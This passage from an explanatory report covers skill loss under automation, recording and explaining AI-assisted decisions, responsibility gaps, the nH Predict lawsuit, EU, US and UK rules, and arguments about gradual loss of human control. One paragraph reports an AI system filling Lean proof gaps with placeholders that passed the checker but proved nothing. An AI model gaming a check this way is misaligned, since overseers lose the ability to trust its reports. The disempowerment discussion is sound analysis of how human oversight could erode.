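
After seven years, managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that could not do this work. They did not realise how much the staff depended on the old program, and the firm's expert left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns. One accountant said the staff had not known that the program recorded them, or even that somebody had to.

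Consultants from the program's supplier traced the errors. The accountants relearned the work from manuals, tax law and old client files, and tried to reconstruct the program's calculations from its spreadsheets. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the switch.

This is a single case, based on interviews rather than tests of skill. But the software was already accurate and transparent, so improving either quality would not have prevented the loss. The accountants could read explanations but saw no reason to while the answers were right.

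### Ways to keep a skill

The most direct remedy is to do some of the work without the machine. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, propose scheduled periods with the AI switched off. The colonoscopy studies happen to test this idea. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it, and the centre in Okumura's study had no AI in half of its rooms. Detection fell in Poland but not at the other centre. If the Polish decline was real, regular unassisted work does not always prevent one.

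Unassisted work can also leave patients worse off. At the Norwegian rates, inexperienced doctors working without the AI would find a polyp in about eight fewer patients per hundred. A hospital could reasonably let experienced doctors work unassisted, since they found no more with AI than without it, and give trainees more of their unaided practice on recordings or simulators.

Simulators let people practise rare failures without harming anyone. Bainbridge thought that a crude simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but that training fast reactions required a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The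 pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising failed instruments. A drill for grid controllers should therefore have them diagnose the fault as well as practise the switching.

People can also commit to an answer before they see the machine's, as the veterinary radiologists did in Fogliato's experiment, so that every case gives them practice. But that experiment measured agreement with the AI, not whether the radiologists kept their skill over several years. In a reply to critics, including van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and two co-authors think such techniques might help and call for proper trials. The method doesn't work where the output appears while the person is still looking, as in colonoscopy.

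Somebody has to measure unaided performance to know whether any of these remedies is working, because results achieved with AI are a poor substitute. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people's scores while using AI overestimated how well they did later without it. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track results with and without AI separately.

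Measuring each doctor separately takes more cases than most hospitals have. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unassisted examinations by the same doctor before the change and another 820 after it. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. Hospitals can pool results across doctors, or show each doctor the same set of recorded examinations every year and count how many known growths the doctor misses. An organisation that can adopt only one of the four remedies should probably start with measurement, because it may find that some skills are not fading.

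### When to let a skill go

Keeping a skill takes time that people could spend on something else. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that if AI reliably spots growths, doctors can concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about the growths. *AI as Teammate* (2026) cites Ke and colleagues' observation that surgeons trained after keyhole surgery became widespread never learned to operate without it, and do not need to. But surgeons sometimes have to switch to open surgery when a keyhole operation goes wrong, which is the kind of rare, difficult case Bainbridge had in mind.

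Letting a skill go is easiest to justify when the machine is reliable and there is a tested fallback that doesn't require the skill. A traffic engineer doesn't need to be able to time every junction by hand if the lights return to a stored timetable when the software fails. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that can be stopped simply and cheaply. A hospital can postpone most colonoscopies for a day if its AI breaks down, but the evening's demand for electricity can't wait, so grid controllers need to stay in practice unless another automatic system can take over.

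Letting the skill go might have been sensible for the accounting firm. Suppose keeping the accountants in practice would cost €20,000 a year, and the firm expects to need the skill once in ten years, when hiring consultants would cost €100,000. The consultants would average €10,000 a year, half the cost of the training. According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the accounting manager blamed complacency for the trouble and still considered the software highly beneficial afterwards.

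The calculation assumes that the firm knows it has lost the skill and that the consultants can start before the tax returns are due. The firm had checked neither when it removed the program. It could have checked both by asking the accountants to prepare a tax return from one client's records without the program, then timing the consultants on the same records.

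## Explaining a decision afterwards and settling who answers for it

When the tax agency began asking questions, the accounting firm had to work out from old spreadsheets and client files what its program had done years earlier. Other operators are asked why their system produced its output and who answers for the result, for example by a customer they refused a loan, a patient whose care they stopped paying for, or a regulator investigating a crash. An operator can explain the output only if somebody kept the right information at the time.

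### What to record

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan in March and the applicant complains in June. The software calculates

score = 0.8 × income − 2 × debts + 4 × years at current address,

with income and debts in thousands of pounds, and recommends a loan for anyone who scores at least 36. The applicant earns £40,000, owes £8,000 according to her credit file and has lived at her address for three years, so she scores 32 − 16 + 12 = 28.

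| What to keep | In this case | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs as the model received them | £40,000, £8,000, three years | The credit agency may have corrected the £8,000 since March |
| The model's version and settings | Version 4.2, pass mark 36 | The supplier may have replaced the model |
| The output | 28, refuse | Staff may remember it wrongly |
| What the reviewer saw | The score and the debts, but not the credit file | She had no way to notice a mistake in the file |
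| What the reviewer did | Accepted the refusal after 20 seconds | She probably checked very little |
| The rule in force | January's lending policy, which let staff approve scores of 25 to 35 with a manager's consent | She could have asked for an exception |

Software can log the inputs, version and output automatically. Recording information about the reviewer takes more planning, but without it a bank can't tell whether the data, the model, the reviewer or the policy was at fault.

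An AI agent makes many choices on the way to its result, and each needs a record. Lumbroso recommends a standard form that lists the options, the recommendation, the reasons, the agent's confidence and a finding that would overturn the choice. He also describes a convention that requires an agent to report what it did not verify. An investigator can test these statements. But an agent can fill in the form and still have chosen for other reasons, so the operator should also keep an automatic log of the files it opened and the actions it took.

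### Why running the model again is not enough

By June the supplier has installed version 5, which gives the same applicant a score of 37. The bank can see from this that she would pass today, but not why she failed in March. If version 5 had also given her 28, the result would have looked like confirmation, even though the new version might have reached that score in a different way.

Keeping the old version solves only part of the problem. If the model takes its inputs from a live feed, staff also need the values it received in March. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one may recommend refusing an application on Monday and approving the same application on Tuesday. The bank could run the old version 100 times on the stored application. If it recommended refusal 60 times, the applicant could reasonably complain that her result was close to a coin toss.

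If the supplier runs the model on its own computers and deletes old versions, the bank can't rerun past decisions. It can ask for a contract that requires the supplier to keep each version for as long as customers can bring claims. A cheaper precaution is to work out, on the day of the decision, which changes to the inputs would have altered it, and store the results.

### What would have had to differ

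Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving this answer to the person affected. A program searches for altered inputs x′ that are close to the real inputs x but produce the desired output y′. It does so by minimising

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model, d measures the distance between the two sets of inputs, and λ is large enough to keep the output near y′. To compare pounds with years, the program divides each change by how much that input typically varies among applicants. The applicant was 8 points short, and any of these changes would have been enough:

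| Change | Typical variation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £50,000 instead of £40,000 | £12,000 | 0.83 |
| Debts of £4,000 instead of £8,000 | £4,000 | 1.00 |
| Five years at her address instead of three | 3 years | 0.67 |

If she really owes only £3,000, she now knows that the mistake in her credit file cost her the loan, and she can contest the refusal. If the file is right, she can pay off £4,000 and apply again, though the bank may have raised its pass mark by then.

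All three explanations are true, but they are not equally useful. The search would choose the five years because that is the smallest change by this measure, but she could only wait. Developers can tell the program to ignore inputs that people can't change, or to show several answers. The bank still controls which answers she sees, and it could leave out an embarrassing one, such as that she would have got the loan in a different postcode. A counterfactual also doesn't justify the formula. She may think a recent move is a poor reason to refuse anyone, and the bank would have to defend its policy.

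This method only requires sending the model extra cases, so it works even when the supplier keeps the model secret. However, it explains only the model's output. If a human reviewer made the final decision, the applicant also needs to know what the reviewer did with the score.

### Whether anyone is to blame

People who agree on what happened may still disagree about who is to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the common view that we can fairly hold someone responsible only if they knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it. A programmer who writes fixed rules meets this condition, and so does an operator who ignores the manual. But a machine that learns from experience changes its own rules while it is in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that we cannot fairly hold anyone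 responsible for some of the resulting harm. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody will answer for that harm.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) observed that in practice somebody usually does get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed that a valve had been signalled to close, and operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. It was stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. Operator error became a standard explanation, although the operators had not designed the panel that misled them. A planning officer who signs an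 AI-drafted report is in a similar position if her council gives her ten minutes to check it.

The usual reply to Matthias is that whoever chose to deploy the system is responsible, because they knew they could not predict each output and went ahead anyway. Matthias thinks responsibility requires control over the machine's behaviour, while his critics think it is enough to control whether to use the machine, for which cases and within what limits.

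This reply works well when the operator was careless, for example if a hospital switched on a sepsis alarm without testing it on its own patients. It is less satisfying when everyone acted reasonably. Say a good trial shows that a model misses 20 of every 1,000 cancers and that doctors miss 30. A hospital that adopts the model and monitors it properly has made a defensible choice, yet a doctor might have caught some of the 20 cancers the model misses. The hospital should answer those patients' questions and perhaps compensate them, but it is hard to say what it did wrong. Medicine already had this problem with drugs that help most patients and seriously harm a few.

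Paying victims doesn't settle every question of responsibility either. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), distinguishes blame for a harm from the duties to explain oneself to those affected, to answer to the public as an official, and to prevent harm. An insurer could compensate every victim of a faulty model even if nobody explained the fault or felt obliged to correct it. Daniel Tigard (2021) is more optimistic and argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with automated systems.

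John Danaher (2022) welcomes some responsibility gaps. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed, any choice wrongs one of them, and letting a machine choose might spare a doctor guilt she does not deserve. But somebody at the hospital still has to decide how the machine ranks patients.

Courts have rarely accepted operators' attempts to blame their software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal heard a claim from a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Inside a large organisation, however, the role of "deployer" may be split between a manager who bought the system, another who set its threshold and a third who decided how many cases each reviewer handles. The organisation should record in advance who answers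 for each choice.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The American insurer UnitedHealth has been arguing in a lawsuit since November 2023 about whether its software made a decision. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict for patients who need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The program compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how long she will stay in a nursing facility. The patients in the lawsuit had Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people.

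The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in May 2022 at 91. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* summarises the complaint. Lokken spent a month in a nursing facility before his doctor ordered physical therapy. Two and a half weeks later, the insurer decided he could safely go home, although a therapist's notes described his muscles as still paralysed and weak. His appeal failed, and he paid about $150,000 to stay in the facility until he died a year later. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that he had therapy, that somebody appealed for him, and that the company did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies the central allegations about nH Predict.

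| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What UnitedHealth answers | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who denied the care? | nH Predict, in place of doctors | Only doctors deny care, and they don't rely on the tool | Nothing yet |
| Did staff have to follow it? | Yes, or risk losing their jobs | No | Only that UnitedHealth must disclose records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined them |
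| Were the denials wrong? | Yes: patients who appeal win over 90% of the time | Denies this | Nothing yet |
| What did members lose? | Care they needed, and premiums for a review by clinicians that they did not get | Denies liability, and argues that the law bars claims about the premiums | Only that UnitedHealth may raise this defence |

The 90% error rate that news reports often attribute to nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, which can't show how many denials were wrong overall. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* reports the complaint's estimate that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The share of all denials that were wrong could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if every patient who did not appeal was rightly refused, to nearly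 100%, if every one was wrongly refused. The 90% figure also describes denials, so it doesn't measure the tool's accuracy unless the tool caused them.

Across the industry, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. Appeals therefore overturned at least 300,000 refusals, though some may have succeeded only because the insurer received a document it had lacked at first.

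UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest account of how nH Predict is used in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses, physical therapists and similar staff, use it to plan for a patient's discharge. They may approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors, who decides by Medicare's criteria.

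Even if all of this is true, the tool may affect who loses coverage, because coordinators also use it to help set each patient's review dates. Suppose it estimates 17 days for one patient and 30 for another with similar needs. If the coordinator schedules reviews to match, a doctor may end the first patient's coverage almost two weeks before anyone considers ending the second's. The doctor makes both decisions, but the software has influenced their timing. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set the dates.

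How free they are to do so depends on their incentives. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected length. For a 20-day estimate, 1% is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients. The target would still have given staff a reason to treat the estimate as a deadline.

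Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth promised in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about care, so the court can decide whether the company kept that promise without judging whether the tool was reasonable. Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's four-stage appeals process. They allege that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins, and pays the few claims that get near the end, so that no case ever reaches a final decision. A judge has to assume at that stage of a lawsuit that such allegations are true, so he did not find that UnitedHealth had done this.

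The plaintiffs then asked for the company's records. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also name the developers and the members of its AI Review Board, and hand over what the board wrote about the tool. UnitedHealth can withhold the tool's source code, data and rules, which the magistrate judge did not consider relevant to the claim that it broke a promise. The plaintiffs therefore can't run Lokken's case through the tool again and will have to rely on records of what staff saw, what managers told them and what the staff did.

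The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to examine the company's records, but nH Predict may not explain all of it, because the company changed its contractor and procedures along with its software.

UnitedHealth had until 29 April to produce the documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In May, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action on behalf of all affected members, and said the case should be ready for trial by December 2027. Both dates may slip, because the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), entered on 1 September,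 gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps.

On the same day, UnitedHealth won permission to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which American courts generally refuse damages for a price that a regulator has accepted. The defence matters because the plaintiffs want to recover part of the premiums, as they explain in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). On that theory, a member paid for a review by clinicians that she didn't get, even if the denial was correct. As of early December 2026, no court has decided whether nH Predict denied anyone's care.

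Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. The case against Cigna involves another tool, and Cigna members asked in October for a class of 3 million (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Cigna's doctors did sign the denials, but the complaint alleges that they signed in batches, at about one denial a second. If so, a promise that a doctor decides every case is worth little unless the insurer also records how long the doctor spent on it.

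### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that seriously affects them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the case and can contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

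The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile-phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer must get an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far different data would have changed the result, may be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

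Customers can sometimes demand the explanation from the supplier. In a German case in 2023, the same court held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But if a bank buys a model and runs it itself, the bank owes the explanation. The GDPR does not exempt firms whose suppliers withhold information, so the bank needs a contract that entitles it to that information.

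These rights don't cover trading or grid control, which rarely involve decisions about individuals, and a company can avoid Article 22 if a person genuinely reviews each case. Britain loosened its own version of the article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets firms make most automated decisions as long as they inform the person and let her contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

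The EU's AI Act partly fills the gap for decisions that people make with an AI system's help. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets human overseers understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 86 lets people seriously harmed by a decision ask the operator to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 covers listed uses such as credit scoring and the pricing of health insurance, but not electricity grids, or medical devices that are high-risk only under product-safety rules.

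The AI Act requires suppliers to provide instructions that let operators interpret the output, and requires operators to assign competent overseers and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be far too short for a dispute, since the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to January 2017. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 86 also depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so people probably can't make much use of it before then.

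A new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes it easier to sue the supplier. If an injured person makes a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in some cases it can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injuries and damaged property, so it would help a patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software but not someone refused a loan.

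### What American law requires in medicine

A 2016 American law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. To qualify, the software must let a doctor independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on it. A supplier that keeps the basis secret should therefore need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration.

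Since January 2025, a separate rule has required makers of certified patient-record software to tell hospitals how they developed and tested the predictive tools they supply with the software. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping much of this requirement.

Under federal rules, Medicare Advantage insurers can't use an algorithm in place of an assessment of the individual patient, as Medscape explains, and a physician or other suitable professional must review any denial on medical grounds. Medicare's administrators added in 2024 that an insurer may consider a predicted length of stay but can't end coverage on that basis alone. Insurers must ensure that the tools they use comply, even if another company built them. A California law in force since 2025 also allows only licensed professionals to issue medical denials, though it doesn't govern Medicare Advantage plans. None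 of these rules entitles patients to see how a tool calculated their estimates.

### Named managers in British finance

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published 12 recommended practices for consultation in June. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explicitly offers these as options, not as a binding standard. It advises firms to choose more explainable AI where feasible, or to consider other controls to compensate for a lack of explanation. For bought systems, it suggests that firms assess the supplier's performance, transparency, data and supply chain, and plan for service interruptions. A firm could follow this advice and still be unable to explain an individual decision.

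British regulators go further by making individuals answerable. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a bank must tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for each main part of its business. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager, but only if it shows that she didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. She need not have predicted the model's output. This test is close to the philosophers' reply to Matthias, because the regulator judges how she chose and supervised the system.

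The FCA applied this approach to AI in October 2026. According to Mondaq (2026), the regulator considers it good practice for senior managers to own the risks of AI in their areas from the design stage. They don't need to be technical experts, but they must understand enough to challenge those experts. The FCA also advises firms to seek contracts that give them notice when a supplier changes its model, and to plan how they would leave a supplier they depend on. The Paypers (2026) adds that firms' incident reports must include significant AI failures and near misses. The FCA's document creates no new rules, but a manager who ignored it would find it harder to argue that she had taken reasonable steps.

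An earlier case shows how regulators may treat a manager who trusts a supplier too readily. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system built by a sister company, and many customers lost access to their accounts. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023, partly because he had not made sure the bank got adequate assurance that the supplier was ready. The system involved no AI, but a manager who accepts a supplier's word that its model works, without asking for test results, takes the same risk.

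## Judging what many delegated decisions do to human control

TSB's regulator could identify a manager responsible for the bank's new system, but nobody is responsible for the combined effect when thousands of organisations each hand over decisions for sensible reasons. Some researchers fear that people will still formally run their institutions but no longer be able to control them.

Handovers can leave everyone worse off even when each one benefits the organisation that makes it. Suppose ten hospitals lend each other radiologists in emergencies. A hospital that lets software read its scans saves £100,000 a year but employs fewer radiologists, which adds £150,000 a year to the expected cost of emergencies across the region. The ten hospitals share that cost equally, so the one that automated pays £15,000 of it and comes out £85,000 ahead. If all ten automate, each saves £100,000 and pays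 £150,000. Any one hospital that then rehired its radiologists would be another £85,000 a year worse off. Yet all ten handovers could pass a cost-benefit test applied to one hospital at a time, such as the first gate in the Santander protocol.

### Where the argument comes from

An early version of this argument, *What failure looks like* (2019) by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Software can learn to reduce reported crime by trying many methods and counting the reports. Learning to prevent crime this way is harder because some crimes are never reported. As machine learning improves, Christiano expects institutions to get much better at hitting their measured targets while drifting away from what people wanted.

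If an English council judged its planning software by speed and by the number of appeals the council lost, the software would score well by recommending approval, because only applicants can appeal. A neighbour's lost daylight would not appear in either figure. Christiano thinks people will correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures. He expects the systems to eventually become too complex for people to correct unaided, so people will automate the correcting too, using software that also works towards something measurable.

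Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that institutions serve people partly because people vote and buy things, but perhaps more because institutions need people's work. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes can take less notice of their citizens, and AI could put many other institutions in the same position, even if no AI system seeks power. For example, a grid company that can run without its human controllers doesn't have to listen when they object.

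Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could be permanent and might end in human extinction. Evidence from trading, planning, energy and medicine can't settle that, but it is more relevant to the weaker claim that people could lose the ability to correct or take back the decisions they have delegated.

Park also worries that people will get used to important decisions whose real logic can't be understood by those who are supposed to govern them. A model may be right often enough to become indispensable, yet the reasons it gives in fluent English may not be valid.

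### What the argument needs

Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Competition pushes organisations to delegate more than they would otherwise choose to.
2. The resulting errors are hard to see, so people don't correct them in time.
3. By the time people see the errors, they depend on the systems too much to withdraw them.
4. Sectors rely on one another, so trouble in one weakens the others' ability to correct it.

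If all four hold, people keep the authority to change course but lose the means.

The premise about competition holds only if organisations that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. This is plainly true of market makers but hardly true of councils, because applicants can't switch to a faster planning authority, though ministers' deadlines may have a similar effect. In British finance, competition has so far led at most a few firms to give agents broad autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will lose work to teams of people and AI before they have to compete with AI alone.

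A law that requires human oversight of every competitor would remove the disadvantage, at least within one country. Kulveit and colleagues reply that firms would look for ways around such a law, especially if it cost them a lot, and that countries compete too. Christiano also expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. Falling behind is plausible for weapons and perhaps for trading, but a country seems unlikely to fall far behind because its doctors confirm cancer diagnoses.

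Errors are hardest to see when they build up slowly or affect people who each see only one case. Knight Capital's staff could see a large position building soon after the market opened, whereas a German driver could not tell from the price at one petrol station whether software had raised margins across the town. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. This makes his account hard to test, since we would also expect rising prosperity if delegation were going well.

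To test the premise about dependence, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) suggest in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* checking whether people could reverse a delegation in practice, not whether they have the right to. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) describes how they might lose that ability. Institutions come to treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. People then lose the capacity to do the work and can't contest the results. This sequence is plausible but not inevitable, and studies of doctors have reached conflicting results on whether delegation erodes their skills.

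Skills can also disappear before the software works, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". If a student expects software to read scans by the time she qualifies, she has less reason to train as a radiologist, and a hospital has less reason to pay for her training. Ten years later, the hospital may have to use the software because there are too few radiologists, even if it turned out worse than expected.

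The premise about sectors is the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs. The support replaces their lost income, but they then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. A more familiar example is a blackout, which can disrupt hospitals, banks and telephone networks at once. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that links between sectors don't by themselves show that a failure will spread. The Iberian blackout, for example, did not spread to the rest of Europe.

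The four premises are not independent, because a hospital that has lost its skilled staff will be slower to notice errors and less able to withdraw the system. If the premises tend to hold together in this way, the chance that all four hold is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. With a guess of 70% for each premise, that product is 24%.

### People already rely on things they don't understand

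Hardly any patient understands anaesthetics, and nobody understands every step that brings coffee to a shop. People still get good results from doctors and markets because they can complain, sue or go elsewhere. If those options are enough, people can rely on an opaque model in the same way, and Park asks for more understanding than people have ever had.

Patients already rely on anaesthetists whose work they don't understand, so not everyone who relies on a system has to understand it. But other people do understand the anaesthetist's work. A second anaesthetist can review what the first one did and won't make all the same mistakes, whereas copies of one model share theirs. Kulveit and colleagues add that officials, soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, and that governments have to allow for this. Our reliance on experts therefore doesn't show that a society could manage if nobody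 independent of the supplier understood its automated systems.

### Organisations withdraw systems that fail

In August 2020, after the pandemic had stopped school exams, England used an algorithm to set students' A-level grades. It lowered nearly 40% of the grades their teachers had proposed. The government abandoned it four days after the results came out.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts such as Kulveit's include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance. The cities that banned rent-setting software are a good example of such resistance. Carl Shulman, in the comments on Christiano's post, doubts that a world only partly under human control would last. He argues that people with reasonably well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and undo most of the harm, while people who had lost the power to do that would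 soon lose nearly all control. In the same exchange, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme took much longer to stop. From 2015, the government looked for overpaid benefits by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and properly claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so she could receive a demand for money she didn't owe. Critics had explained the fault publicly by early 2017, but the government kept relying on averaging until November 2019. A court later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

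Neither system was AI, and anyone could follow Robodebt's arithmetic. The students all got their results on the same day and could compare them with their teachers' grades, which could replace them. Robodebt's victims each received a separate letter and had to prove it wrong, and the government expected the scheme to save money. Organisations do withdraw bad systems, and seem to do so quickly when the errors are obvious and a substitute is available. The argument's premises describe the other cases, where errors are hidden and people depend on the system.

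Kulveit and colleagues would also say resistance gets harder with time. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so workers who wait until software can replace them lose most of their leverage.

### AI may help people understand

AI can also read more records than any auditor, rerun decisions with one detail changed, and simulate what a hundred trading programs would do in a crash. If it makes such checks easy enough, people could understand their institutions better than they do now, even after delegating many more decisions.

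Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would then need one AI system to review another. As a partial answer, Park wants systems that make consequential recommendations to list the claims each decision rests on in a form that independent software can check, so that nobody has to rely on the system's own justification.

Park accepts that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer the wrong question. Software could prove that a switching plan keeps a power line below 60 MW, for example, but not that an engineer was right to enter 60 instead of 45. He also describes an AI system that was asked to write out a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing, and somebody still had to notice this.

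This is probably the best of the three objections, because the tools are improving quickly and people can already use many of them. It is most convincing for problems such as power flows, where a separate calculation can confirm the answer, and least convincing for judgements such as whether an extension spoils a street. It also depends on people wanting the explanations, and the accountants who forgot how to do their work rarely looked at the ones their program offered.

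### Signs that would tell the views apart

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would be useful, but they measure how much people have delegated, which optimists also expect to increase. To test which view is right, researchers need measures for which the two sides predict different results.

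| Sign | If people are losing control | If they are keeping it | Does anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of systems an organisation could switch off for a week | Falls as delegation grows | Holds steady, because organisations maintain fallbacks | Not directly; a British survey covers exit plans for suppliers |
| Time from the start of an error to its detection | Lengthens | Shortens, as AI helps with auditing | Only in investigations of particular failures |
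| Number of people able to do the work unaided | Falls below the number needed in an outage | Stays above it | Only in occasional studies, mostly of doctors |
| Time from detecting a fault to withdrawing the system | Lengthens | Stays short | Only case by case |

An organisation should test the first sign by switching systems off rather than asking managers what would happen. It should also switch off groups of systems together, because systems that share a supplier can fail at the same time. Six nurses may be able to cover for any one of a hospital's 40 systems, but not for ten at once. Some systems, such as the relays that protect power lines, act too fast for people to replace them, and these should pass if an independent automatic fallback works.

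The nearest real figures come from surveys of British financial firms. In the 2026 survey, firms classed many of their cloud providers as highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested exit plans, according to Lewis Silkin. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported with such providers. The three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54%. A tested exit plan shows that a firm could change suppliers, not that it could work without the system for a week. In the 2024 survey, 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, according to Lewis Silkin (2024).

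Regulators elsewhere mostly track how widely AI is used. In early 2025, the Financial Stability Board asked its members how they monitor AI and received 28 replies. A large majority of respondents collected data on AI use, but few asked firms how critical their AI systems were or collected data on whether AI was making markets move together.

Companies rarely discuss the problem in public. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 large companies for 24 risks from AI. One was loss of human agency, which includes delegating key decisions to AI. Four of the world's 100 largest companies acknowledged it, all of them in the information sector. None of the 100 companies drawn at random from the next 900 did. The other companies may manage the risk without mentioning it, but outsiders have little public information to judge by.

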